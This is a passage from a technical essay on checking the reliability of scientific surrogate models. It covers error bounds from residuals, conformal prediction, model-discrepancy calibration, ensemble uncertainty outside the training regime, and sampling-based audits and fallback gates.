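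Now let the rows be (1, 1) and (1, 1.001), with *f* = (2, 2.001). The solution is again (1, 1). A surrogate that gives (2, 0) has a residual of only 0.001, yet its answer is off by 1.41. The two equations are almost the same, so they fix the sum of the unknowns but hardly constrain the difference. Mathematicians call such a system ill-conditioned. Because ‖*A*⁻¹‖ is about 2,000, the bound correctly shows that the error could be as large as 2. However, the bound can be nearly as large for a good answer. The answer (1.0005, 1) has a residual of 0.0007 and an error of 0.0005, but its bound is 1.4.

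The derivation does not use the training data, so the bound is as good outside the training regime as inside it. In *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025) treat the network as a black box and apply the same two inequalities to partial differential equations (PDEs), which govern most physical simulations. For a PDE, the right measure of the residual is hard to compute on a complicated shape. They compute it on two simpler shapes, one enclosing the original shape and one fitting inside it, to get an upper and a lower limit on the error.

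Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, tested how tight such bounds are in practice. One test used Poisson's equation, −*u*″ = *a*, on an interval of length *L*, where the error at any point is at most *L*²/8 times the largest residual, plus the largest error at the two ends. Their network had a residual of at most 0.1105 on an interval of length 1, which contributes 0.0138, and the error at the ends raised the bound to 0.0162. The bound was still useful, though it was about five times the true error of 0.0031.

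The bound was much looser for the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves. The test problem was deliberately set close to resonance, where a small push produces a large response. The network's true error was 0.0007, and the certified bound was 18. As with the answer (1.0005, 1), the bound has to allow for a residual in the worst possible direction, but the actual residual happened to cause little error.

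The residual also needs checking everywhere, including between grid points. Hsiang and colleagues give the example of adding a small ripple to a smooth input, with the ripple exactly zero at all eight points of a grid. A check at those points detects no change in the input, although the operator's output shifts by 0.1 everywhere. They therefore calculate limits that hold between grid points too. The same issue arises for physics-informed networks, because developers train them to make the residual small at selected points. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, proved that such a network approaches the true solution as its residuals shrink, provided that the approximations stay within a compact set of functions. Roughly speaking, this condition rules out ever sharper wiggles between the points.

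A tight error bound can also show that a network is inaccurate. *Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems* (2026) derives bounds for problems with moving boundaries, such as melting and contact between solids. In a test with no known exact solution, the bounds were nearly exact, and they showed that the trained networks had errors larger than the solution itself. A low training loss cannot rule out such errors, because it does not bound them.

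The method fails for a different reason in chaotic systems, where the error bound can grow too quickly to be useful. If small differences in a system can double every two days, an error of 0.01 could grow to 1.3 in two weeks, and after 100 days the bound would be about 10¹³, far beyond any value the variable can take. Hsiang and colleagues ran into this problem with the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos. They fed a network's predictions back into it for 25 steps and could not turn the residuals into a useful error bound. The residuals were still informative. They stayed below 10 for eight steps, then jumped to around 100,000 because the predicted field had developed sharp features that the equation does not allow.

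Without an equation, there is no residual. For a global weather model with 572.5 million parameters, Hsiang and colleagues certified only that the highest temperature it predicted anywhere in California, at one hour in July 2023, was at most 47.24°C. This proves a limit on the model's output but not on the real temperature.

Even a perfect residual bound shows only how closely an answer satisfies the equations, which may themselves be incomplete. The equations used for Humboldt Glacier leave out the ocean, so a proof that a surrogate nearly solves them would not cover errors caused by that omission.

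### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no equations and makes no assumption about how the surrogate works. The basic recipe is short:

1. Set aside *n* calibration cases that played no part in training, and obtain the true output for each.
2. Record the surrogate's absolute error on each case, and sort the errors.
3. Let *q* be the *k*-th smallest error, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up.
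4. For a new input *μ*, report the interval *S*(*μ*) ± *q*.

The interval contains the true output with probability at least 1 − *α*. With 99 calibration cases and *α* = 0.1, *q* is the 90th smallest error. If the new case is like the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. With eight or fewer calibration cases, *k* is larger than *n* and the only valid 90 percent interval is infinite.

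The statistical term for "like the other 99" is exchangeable. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), which applies the method to polynomial surrogates, defines cases as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but runs from this year's design are generally not exchangeable with runs from next year's.

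The "true output" in the recipe can come from a reference simulation or from an experiment. If it comes from a simulation, the interval covers only the gap between the surrogate and that simulation.

Researchers have applied the recipe to many surrogates in the past year. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses surrogates with few calibration cases, and *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces* (2026) extends the guarantee to neural operators that engineers use in design decisions. In *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026), intervals with a 90 percent target contained the reference value 89.11 percent of the time. The paper attributes the shortfall to chance in a calibration set of only 200 cases, which is plausible because coverage for a single output varies by about 2 percentage points from one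 set of 200 to another.

That guarantee applies to each point of the predicted field separately. With 90 percent intervals, about 1,000 points in a field of 10,000 would lie outside their intervals on average, so the band should not be read as covering the whole field. The probability is also an average over inputs. The intervals would still be valid if they contained the true value in the easy 90 percent of cases and missed it in the hard 10 percent. A scientist relying on one prediction usually wants a guarantee for that particular input, but *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) notes that conformal methods cannot give one without further assumptions.

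### Reweighting for a shift in conditions

If the inputs will come from a new distribution, an analyst can sometimes restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. This requires the relationship between input and output to stay the same. A surrogate of a deterministic simulation automatically meets this requirement, because the simulation always produces the same output for a given input.

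Each calibration case gets the weight *p*new(*μ*)/*p*cal(*μ*), which is how likely its input *μ* is under the new conditions relative to the old. The new case gets its weight from the same formula, and the analyst treats its unknown error as infinite. Then *q* is the smallest error for which the cases with errors up to *q* carry at least a fraction 1 − *α* of the total weight.

Suppose that 90 of 100 calibration cases have mild conditions and 10 have severe ones, and that half of future cases will be severe. Each mild case has weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each severe case has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5. A new severe case brings the total weight to 105, so the cases with errors up to *q* must have a combined weight of at least 94.5, which is 90% of the total. If the surrogate does worse in severe conditions, *q* is the second largest of the ten severe errors. Without weights, *q* would be the smallest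 of the ten, and the interval would be too narrow.

Now suppose that only one of the 100 calibration cases was severe. That case has weight 50, the new case has weight 50, and the 99 mild cases have a combined weight of 50. The new case accounts for a third of the total, more than the 10 percent allowed, so the interval is infinite. If no calibration case was severe, the formula divides by zero, and no other weights would help, because the calibration errors would be the same however accurate the surrogate was in severe conditions.

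A related result covers more general shifts. With equal weights, coverage is at least 1 − *α* − *d*, where *d* measures how much the new case's distribution differs from that of the calibration cases, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. Strictly, *d* is the total variation distance between the dataset and the same dataset with a calibration case and the new case swapped.

Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, show how quickly *d* can reach 1 when a surrogate predicts a whole field and conditions change over time. In their simplest example, the values at *p* grid points start as independent noise with standard deviation 1, and all of them then drift at the same rate. If the drift between calibration and use is *s*, then

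*d* = 2Φ(*s*√(*p*/2)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take a drift of 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation. With one grid point, *d* is 0.06 and a 90 percent guarantee falls to 84 percent. With 100 points it falls to 38 percent, and with 10,000 points nothing remains of it. Each point adds a little evidence that conditions have changed, and together they make the old and new fields easy to tell apart. For the heat equation without any grid, Stiller and colleagues prove that *d* equals 1 between any two different times, however close.

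Neighbouring points in real data are correlated, so the loss is usually slower. Stiller and colleagues advise calibrating only the part of the field that matters, such as the depths of a lake where certain fish live. They tested a version of reweighting that estimates only the mean and covariance of the inputs. The tests used simulated equations and measurements of heat pulses in a material, fluorescence under a microscope and water temperatures in Lake Maggiore. This version was the only method they tried that consistently reached 90 percent coverage.

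An infinite interval always contains the truth, so coverage alone makes the method look better than it is. The paper therefore reports separately how often the intervals were infinite. It argues that in safety-critical work an infinite interval is often more valuable than a narrow one that is wrong. That seems right, since an engineer who sees an infinite interval at least knows to get more data. The formal guarantee covers only linear equations with Gaussian or similar starting conditions.

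In design work, an engineer who searches thousands of inputs for the best prediction tends to pick one whose predicted value is better than its true value. Because inputs chosen this way are not random draws, intervals calibrated on random draws can miss their true values more often than the stated error rate, even when the inputs lie well inside the training regime.

### Statistical models of a simulator's error

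The gap between a simulation and the world needs a different treatment. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave the formulation that most later work builds on. In its simplest form, a measurement *z* under conditions *μ* is

*z* = *x*(*μ*, *θ*) + *δ*(*μ*) + *ε*

where *x* is the simulation, *θ* stands for its uncertain physical parameters, *δ* is the model discrepancy and *ε* is measurement error. They represented *δ* as a Gaussian process with mean zero and estimated it together with *θ*. Without *δ*, calibration has to blame every mismatch on the parameters or on noise.

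Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014), used an invented machine to show how badly this can go. The machine turns effort *E* into work *W*. The model is a straight line, *W* = *βE*, where *β* is the machine's efficiency. The invented reality includes friction:

*W* = 0.65*E*/(1 + 0.05*E*)

The true efficiency, meaning the slope at low effort, is 0.65. In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O'Hagan (2015) fitted the line to 91 noisy measurements with effort between 0.1 and 4 and obtained a slope of 0.571 with a standard error of 0.012. Multiplying the slope and its standard error by the effort gives the predictions below.

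| Effort | True work | Straight-line prediction | Error, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.14 ± 0.02 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.28 ± 0.05 | 2 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.43 ± 0.07 | 6 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 11.42 ± 0.24 | 20 |

The line fits well inside the range of the data, where O'Hagan remarks that it takes a lot of data to see any curve at all. Outside that range it is badly wrong, and the error bar does not show this. With unlimited measurements over the same range, the estimated slope converges to 0.565 with a standard error of zero, so more data make the analyst certain of a wrong value. If the measurements come from efforts between 2 and 6, the slope converges to 0.529 instead. *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025) reran the example with a different method, and the estimate again converged to the wrong value.

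Adding a discrepancy term helps within the range of the training data. O'Hagan shows that predictions at an effort of 1.5 become accurate and improve with more data. The error bar on the efficiency becomes much wider, which better reflects the uncertainty, but it still excludes 0.65 because the data can't separate *θ* from *δ*. For any slope, some discrepancy function makes up the difference exactly.

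The discrepancy term *δ* corrects little far beyond the data, because the correlations in a Gaussian process fade with distance and the estimate of *δ* returns to its mean of zero. With a slope of 0.565, the true discrepancy is −0.09 at an effort of 4 and −4.8 at an effort of 20, so the estimated correction approaches zero where the error is large. The error bar widens only up to a maximum, and the analyst has no measurements at high efforts to set that maximum.

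O'Hagan's remedy is to supply more knowledge about the machine. Friction causes no loss at zero effort and a greater loss as effort rises, so the discrepancy should start at zero and then decrease. Building in these conditions improves the estimate of the efficiency. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) also found that the Kennedy–O'Hagan method does well on this example when given such information, but notes that conditions on the slope of an unknown error are hard to obtain. Anyone who knew the friction law well enough to extrapolate it would probably include it in the model.

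*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) suggests checking whether the mismatches that remain after calibration form a smooth pattern and, if they do, adding a discrepancy term. They would for the simple machine, where the line is too low at small efforts and too high at large ones, but the pattern would be visible only with enough data to distinguish it from the noise.

### Extrapolation that rests on reliable physics

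*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) raises another objection to the discrepancy term, which describes errors in the quantity that people measured. The quantity of interest is often one that nobody has measured, so there are no data from which to estimate its discrepancy.

They propose putting the error term inside the model, where the doubtful assumption enters. Most physical models combine highly reliable theory, such as conservation of energy, with less reliable components, such as a formula for friction. An error term attached to the friction formula affects everything the model calculates, so measurements of one output can help estimate the uncertainty of another.

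On this account, extrapolation is defensible when the reliable theory holds in the new conditions and each doubtful component stays within the range where people have calibrated and tested it. Both conditions can be met because a component often depends on different variables from the system as a whole. For example, a formula for how steel stretches depends on the local strain and temperature. The steel in a building taller than any that engineers have tested may still experience only familiar strains.

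Oliver and colleagues use the example of a mass on a spring with a damper. The modeller has measurements of position for masses of 1 and 2, and must predict the maximum speed of a mass of 5. The model combines a reliable theory, Newton's second law, with a doubtful description of the damper, which it treats as constant. In the example's invented reality, the damper weakens as its fluid warms up. They consider three modellers with different knowledge.

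A modeller who believes the model is perfect fits the data closely and estimates the spring constant at 2.95, when the true value is 3. But the measurements are so accurate that even the small mismatches would be extremely improbable if the model were perfect, so the modeller must reject it. A modeller who knows only that the damper is faulty can widen the error bars until they cover the data, but has no basis for predicting how large the fault will be for a heavier mass. According to Oliver and colleagues, this modeller should not extrapolate, however good the fit.

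The last modeller has noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so the fluid's temperature should vary less and the constant-damper assumption should be more accurate. Error bars based on the mass of 1 should then be wide enough, or too wide, for the mass of 5. The modeller can partly test this argument by repeating the calibration with the mass of 2. The spread in damping needed to fit the data fell from 0.041 to 0.023, as expected, and the prediction for the mass of 5 was consistent with the true value.

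The trend from 1 to 2 could still have reversed before 5. The extrapolation is reasonable because the trend has a physical explanation, but Oliver and colleagues admit that their procedure may not detect a mistake in such physical knowledge, or a phenomenon nobody has thought of. The example is also tiny and has a known answer.

The argument supports the hybrid models that Jakeman, Barba and colleagues single out, in which a network supplies one component and trusted equations supply the rest. It does not support a surrogate that maps inputs directly to outputs, because such a surrogate has no reliable part on which to base the prediction. Even with a hybrid, someone still has to notice when conditions take the network outside its tested range.

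### Whether error bars widen outside the training regime

Ideally, a network's own error bar would warn when a prediction is outside the training data. The most common way to produce an error bar is a deep ensemble, in which developers train several copies of a network from different random starting points and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. They hope the training data will make the predictions agree where there are data, and that the predictions will diverge elsewhere.

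The average squared error of the copies equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance among them, and the spread measures only the variance. Three networks that predict 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 have a spread of 0.1 whether the truth is 10 or 12. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a comparison of methods for engineering simulations, points out that the spread is calculated without comparing the new input with the training inputs. Developers therefore have to test whether the spread reveals unfamiliar inputs.

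Tests have given mixed results. The most worrying come from Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. They trained networks to predict energies and forces in carbon, using 4,788 arrangements of atoms from diamond, graphite and graphene, and built ensembles of 100 networks in four ways. They then calculated properties that the training data did not cover directly, including the energy of compressed or stretched crystals and the frequencies at which atoms vibrate. The spread of each ensemble's predictions often levelled off, or even shrank, while the errors grew. This may be partly because the networks used the hyperbolic tangent, a function that flattens out for large inputs. It limits the networks' outputs, and therefore their spread, but the energy of a crystal keeps rising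 as it is compressed.

Copies of a model can share an error even under familiar conditions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), nine of ten networks predicted the deformation of a car's bumper beam with average errors of about 2.5 percent. In two of the five test crashes, their predictions differed by only a few millimetres, but the reference simulation lay outside this narrow band at almost every moment.

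*Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a surrogate for plasma stability in two fusion devices, Alcator C-Mod and SPARC. The spread among five networks' predictions rose with distance from the centre of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The prediction intervals were still inaccurate for the most extreme SPARC plasmas, where the stated and actual coverage differed by about 9 percentage points on average. The intervals also reflected only disagreement among the networks, not errors in the simulation that produced the training data.

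Gaussian processes compare new inputs with the training inputs. Suppose there is one data point and the correlation at distance *t* is exp(−*t*²/2), with distance measured in units of the process's length scale. The predicted standard deviation at distance *t* is then *σ*√(1 − exp(−*t*²)), where *σ* is the prior standard deviation. It is zero at the data point, 0.80*σ* at a distance of 1, and almost *σ* at a distance of 3. The error bar therefore always widens away from the data point, but it never exceeds *σ*, however large the real error becomes.

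*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a formula for turbulence inside a fluid simulation, the kind of doubtful component Oliver and colleagues describe. With 80,000 training points, the Gaussian process was about 20 times as accurate as an ensemble of 40 networks inside the training regime. Outside it their accuracy was similar, and the ensemble had the best error bars by one standard score in both tests. This problem was much easier than carbon crystals because it had only two inputs and a known formula for the answer.

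In these studies, the spread sometimes grows as cases become less familiar and sometimes doesn't, and no theory yet predicts which will happen for a new problem. Developers can learn more by withholding a range of conditions from training and measuring the errors there. It is safer to use the spread to decide when to stop relying on the surrogate. *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion* (2026) describes a system that maps underground rock from aircraft measurements. If five networks disagree by more than they do on 95 percent of familiar cases, the system sends the measurement to the full solver.

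That rule catches the cases where the networks disagree but misses any where they agree and are wrong, like the two bumper crashes. Counting those requires also running the full solver on some of the cases that passed the check.

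## What can be learned by recomputing a sample

Recomputing every answer would defeat the purpose of a surrogate, but a few hundred reference runs on randomly chosen inputs can put an upper bound on how often it fails. They can also correct an average over millions of its answers. Neither use requires knowledge of how the surrogate works.

### Random audits

Suppose a surrogate has produced a million answers, and an analyst picks *n* at random and recomputes them. If a fraction *p* of the million would fail the check, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the analyst finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence.

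With *n* = 300, the limit is 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent or more, an audit of this size would find a failure at least 95 percent of the time. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 recomputations without a failure. The best Humboldt Glacier model took 4.18 hours a run. At that rate, 300 recomputations take 52 days on one processor, and 3,000 take nearly a year and a half.

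Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of side effects that never appeared in a trial, and it also works for subgroups, such as one age group. In that case, *n* is the size of the subgroup. If only 30 of 300 audited inputs had severe conditions, the limit for those conditions is about 10 percent.

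Results from a recomputed sample apply only to the population from which the analyst drew it, so the sample has to come from the application domain. The analyst should also draw the sample after the surrogate's answers are final. Otherwise the developer could tune the surrogate to the sampled inputs, knowingly or not. If the developer retrains the surrogate on the failures, the analyst needs to draw and recompute a new sample, because the retrained model is a new surrogate.

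The audit also needs a criterion for what counts as a failure, such as an error above 5 percent in the quantity of interest. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial before interpreting a count of zero. The criterion should cover runs where the reference simulation crashes, because dropping them may remove the most unusual inputs from the audit.

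### Correcting an average

Often people want an average, such as the expected change in a glacier's mass, and can use the recomputed runs to improve the estimate itself. The analyst draws a large number *N* of inputs, runs the surrogate on all of them, and runs the reference simulation on a random *n*. Let *a* be the average of the *n* reference results, *b* the surrogate's average over the same *n* inputs, and *c* its average over all *N*. The multifidelity estimate, also called a control variate estimate, is

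*a* + *β*(*c* − *b*)

where *β* is a constant. Suppose that *a* = 52, *b* = 57 and *c* = 56. The surrogate's average is 1 higher on the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample happens to contain too many high-output inputs. With *β* = 1, the estimate is therefore 51.

The surrogate seems to be about 5 too high in this example, but the estimate is unbiased however wrong the surrogate is. Both *b* and *c* are averages of the same function over inputs from the same distribution, so they have the same expected value, and the correction *c* − *b* is zero on average. The estimate's expected value is therefore that of *a*, which is the true average of the reference simulation.

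A good surrogate makes the estimate more precise. Let *σ*ₓ and *σ*ₛ be the standard deviations of the reference and surrogate outputs, and *ρ* their correlation. If surrogate runs are nearly free, *N* can be so large that *c* hardly varies, and the variance of the estimate is

(*σ*ₓ² − 2*βρσ*ₓ*σ*ₛ + *β*²*σ*ₛ²)/*n*

The variance is smallest at *β* = *ρσ*ₓ/*σ*ₛ, where it equals (1 − *ρ*²)*σ*ₓ²/*n*. Without the surrogate it would be *σ*ₓ²/*n*. A correlation of *ρ* = 0.95 leaves 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, or about 10 percent, of the variance, so *n* reference runs give the same precision as roughly 10*n* runs without the surrogate.

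When surrogate runs take noticeable time, the analyst must divide a fixed amount of computing between the surrogate and the reference model. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) gives a formula for the best division. With one surrogate whose runs take a fraction *w* of the time of a reference run, the share of the variance that remains under this division is [√(1 − *ρ*²) + *ρ*√*w*]².

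| Correlation | Surrogate nearly free | Surrogate takes 1% of the time | Surrogate takes 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 84% | 105% |
| 0.80 | 36% | 46% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 17% | 38% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 6% | 21% |

A surrogate that takes a tenth of the time but is poorly correlated is worse than no surrogate. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to train the surrogate. Still, estimators in this family cut the Humboldt Glacier calculation from 805 days to 36.

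Chaudhuri and Willcox stress that the correlation has to hold for the statistic the analyst wants. If the analyst wants to estimate how often a part fails, the two models need to classify the same inputs as failures. Suppose their outputs follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.95, and each model counts its highest 1 percent of outputs as failures. The two models then agree on only about two thirds of the failures, and more than half of the variance in the estimate remains.

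### Prediction-powered inference

The same formula works with measurements in place of reference runs. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) consider a scientist with *n* measured cases and a much larger number *N* of cases with only machine learning predictions. Their estimate of the average outcome is the average prediction over the *N* cases, minus the average error (prediction minus measurement) over the *n* cases. In the notation above, this is *c* − (*b* − *a*), the multifidelity estimate with *β* = 1. They note that survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

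Suppose a model predicts 10,000 outcomes with an average of 52.0 and a standard deviation of 9.5. In 100 measured cases the predictions are 1.5 too high on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 3. The estimate is 52.0 − 1.5 = 50.5, with a 95 percent interval of

±1.96 √(3²/100 + 9.5²/10,000) = ±0.6

If the outcomes themselves have a standard deviation of 10, the 100 measurements alone would give an interval of ±2.0. Treating the predictions as measurements would give 52.0 ± 0.2, a much narrower interval centred on the wrong value.

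Unlike reference runs, measurements also correct for the simulation's own errors.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the basic method requires the measured and unmeasured cases to come from the same population and the model to have been trained on other data. In its test on house prices predicted from satellite images, reusing the training data made the confidence intervals too narrow. If a scientist measures only the easy cases, they don't represent the same population as the rest, and the correction may be wrong for the unmeasured cases.

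A popular variant estimates the best *β* from the measurements, so that poor predictions get little weight, but it works less well with small samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with normally distributed data, this variant improves on the measurements alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), even with unlimited predictions. The threshold is 0.24 for 20 measurements and 0.10 for 100. A good surrogate should easily exceed this threshold under familiar conditions, but its correlation under new conditions may be unknown.

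### Delayed acceptance

Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard method for Bayesian calibration, takes a random walk through the possible parameter values, spending the most time at the most probable ones. Each step proposes a new value and moves to it with a probability that depends on how well it fits the data compared with the current value. Every proposal normally requires a reference run, including the many that are rejected.

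Delayed acceptance uses a surrogate to screen out poor proposals first. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) traces the method to Christen and Fox in 2005. Let *P*(*θ*) be the probability of the value *θ* according to the reference simulation, and *Q*(*θ*) its probability according to the surrogate. If the walk is equally likely to propose a move in either direction, the steps are:

1. Propose a new value *θ*′.
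2. Let it through the screen with probability *Q*(*θ*′)/*Q*(*θ*), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
3. If it passes, run the reference simulation and move to *θ*′ with probability [*P*(*θ*′)/*P*(*θ*)]/[*Q*(*θ*′)/*Q*(*θ*)], or with certainty if this is above 1.

Suppose two values A and B are equally probable, but the surrogate wrongly rates B as twice as probable as A. A move from A to B always passes the screen, and the walk then makes it half the time. A move from B to A passes half the time, and the walk then always makes it. The two moves are equally likely, so the walk spends equal time at A and B, as it should.

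The surrogate's errors therefore waste computation but do not distort the final distribution if the walk is long enough. But if the surrogate assigns near-zero probability to a region that is actually probable, the walk may take impractically long to find it.

In a test described in *Delayed acceptance sampling with Hamiltonian proposal subchains for random field materials inference* (2026), a sampler of this kind was more than 60 times as efficient as a basic one, partly because it used the surrogate's derivatives to propose better moves. The method also helps check the surrogate. *Neural network surrogates with uncertainty quantification for inverse problems* (2026) includes a proof that the acceptance probability after the reference run approaches 1 as the surrogate's error vanishes, so a low acceptance rate suggests that the surrogate is inaccurate.

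Some samplers save more computation by running the reference simulation only when the surrogate's estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Their results depend on whether that estimate is accurate.

### Fallback gates

A gate also recomputes selected inputs, but outside calibration. It computes a warning score for each input and sends the doubtful ones to the reference simulation. Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, trained networks to predict a system's state after any of several time intervals. Their score compares one prediction over the full interval with the result of two successive predictions, each over half the interval. The two results should agree, so a large difference suggests an error.

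They tested the gate on chemical reaction fronts, gas flow with shock waves, and a bouncing ball. Sending the 25 percent of cases with the highest scores to the reference solver cut the average error by 43 to 52 percent. Sending a random 25 percent would have cut it by about 25 percent, roughly half as much. The whole procedure was still about three times as fast as the solver alone. All of the remaining error was in cases the gate had not sent to the solver.

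The score was useful in 53 of 54 combinations of system, time interval and test conditions. The exception was the ball at one time interval, when gravity and bounciness were far from their values in the training data. In that combination, the score ranked a random high-error case as riskier than a random lower-error case only 44 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a useless score. The errors came from miscounting bounces, which the score did not reflect.

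A gate can also send so many cases to the solver that nothing is saved. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, replaced one part of a simulation of a collapsing star, the calculation of how neutrinos exchange energy with matter in each grid cell. Let the solver's time per cell be 1, the surrogate's *r* and the gate's *g*. If the gate sends a fraction *d* of cells to the solver, the average time per cell is *g* + *d* + (1 − *d*)*r*. This is below 1 only if

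*d* < (1 − *g* − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

In their code, *r* was 0.17 and *g* was 0.39, so the gate could save time only if it sent fewer than 53 percent of cells to the solver. It typically sent about 97 percent, and up to 99.7 percent with other networks. The simulation ran slightly slower than it did without the surrogate.

The results probably differ from the previous study's because the predictions were used differently. Lakshmanan and Chopra's gate checked individual predictions, each made from a given starting state. In the star simulation, each output became the input for the next step, and small errors soon led to states unlike any in the training data. The gate correctly flagged these states. It detected large errors almost perfectly but small ones poorly, and in one run that never crashed, the density drifted to 19.9 percent below its correct value over 6,000 steps.

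An analyst can estimate how many failures a gate misses by recomputing a random sample of the cases it accepts. Suppose a gate sends 2,500 of 10,000 independent cases to the solver and accepts the surrogate's output for the other 7,500. If the analyst recomputes a random 300 of those 7,500 and finds no failures, then with 95 percent confidence, fewer than about 75 undetected failures remain. This takes 2,800 solver runs in total instead of 10,000.

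### Rare failures and single claims

These methods give guarantees about rates and averages, which can be a poor guide to the answers people care about most. Suppose a surrogate screens 10,000 materials for a valuable property that only 20 of them have. It finds all 20 but wrongly flags 50 others. Its failure rate is 0.5 percent, yet 50 of the 70 materials it flags lack the property. A scientist who publishes one of the 70 cannot rely on the overall rate. The audit would need to sample the flagged materials separately, or the scientist could recompute that material.

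Small samples also miss rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is badly wrong, an audit of 300 has a 74 percent chance of finding nothing. The 3/*n* limit of 1 percent is still correct, but it doesn't reflect how severe the failures are, so it is of little use if a failure could destroy a reactor.

Estimating the probability of a rare event directly takes many reference runs. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, getting a standard error of 10 percent of that value requires about a million runs. Importance sampling reduces the number by using the surrogate to find where the event seems likely and concentrating the reference runs there. The analyst then weights each result by how likely its input is in actual use, divided by how likely that input was to be drawn. Chaudhuri and Willcox explain that the estimate stays unbiased even if the surrogate is wrong, as long as every input that could occur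 has some chance of being drawn.

In practice that chance can be too small. Suppose the surrogate misses a kind of failure that accounts for 1 in 1,000 real cases, and the analyst therefore samples such inputs only once in 100,000 draws. A thousand reference runs will almost certainly include none of them, so the estimate will be too low, with no sign of the error in the results. Drawing some of the inputs from the original distribution reduces this risk but takes more runs.

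### When an optimiser chooses the input

An optimiser tends to pick inputs whose performance the surrogate overestimates, and the error can be large. Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true performance of 100, and the surrogate's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 2. On average, the highest prediction will be about 106.5, which overstates that design's performance by 6.5.

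If a failure means an error of more than 6, only 0.27 percent of the predictions fail. A random audit of 300 predictions therefore has a 44 percent chance of finding no failures, even though the highest prediction fails about 74 percent of the time.

Searching with a surrogate can still help when the designs differ in true performance. If that performance also has a standard deviation of 2, the highest prediction averages about 109.2, and the chosen design's true performance averages about 104.6. The chosen design is better than average, but by only half as much as predicted.

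Real errors are seldom independent across designs. They often cluster in regions with little training data, which can make the problem worse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated on random data, yet none of the performance it predicts for the best choice is real. The model is wrong only in a small region, which hardly affects its average error, but the optimiser selects its best choice from that region. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of power electronics, predictions were most optimistic for the designs selected for the lowest stress in a ceramic layer, where they were off by about a quarter. Two rounds of running the reference simulation on selected designs and retraining on the results removed most of the error in the best compromise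 designs.

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem on aircraft wings described by 38 numbers. The surrogate took about a second to score a wing, while the reference simulation took about 30 processor-hours on average. In one method, an optimiser made 4,096 surrogate evaluations, and the team then simulated the 32 wings with the highest predicted scores. They repeated this ten times for each of three levels of lift. At the lowest level, none of the 320 simulations produced a valid result. At the other two levels, four and five of the ten searches found at least one valid wing. When the optimiser could use each simulation result to guide its next proposals, six of the ten searches found a valid wing at the lowest level, and all ten did at each of the other two.

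A wing could be invalid without being a bad design, because the simulation first has to fill the space around it with a mesh, and this step often failed. Of 1,913 shapes that had failed, 605 could be meshed with different settings. The surrogate was trained only on simulations that worked, so it gave some shapes high scores that the reference simulation could not confirm.

Anyone who intends to use a selected design should therefore recompute it, however well the surrogate performed in a random audit. Choosing among the 32 wings by their simulated performance removes the surrogate's error from the final comparison. The simulation's own errors remain, and the choice now favours wings whose performance the simulation overestimates. Finding those errors requires a physical test of the chosen wing.

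## Case studies: an airfoil, a storage tank and a fusion shot

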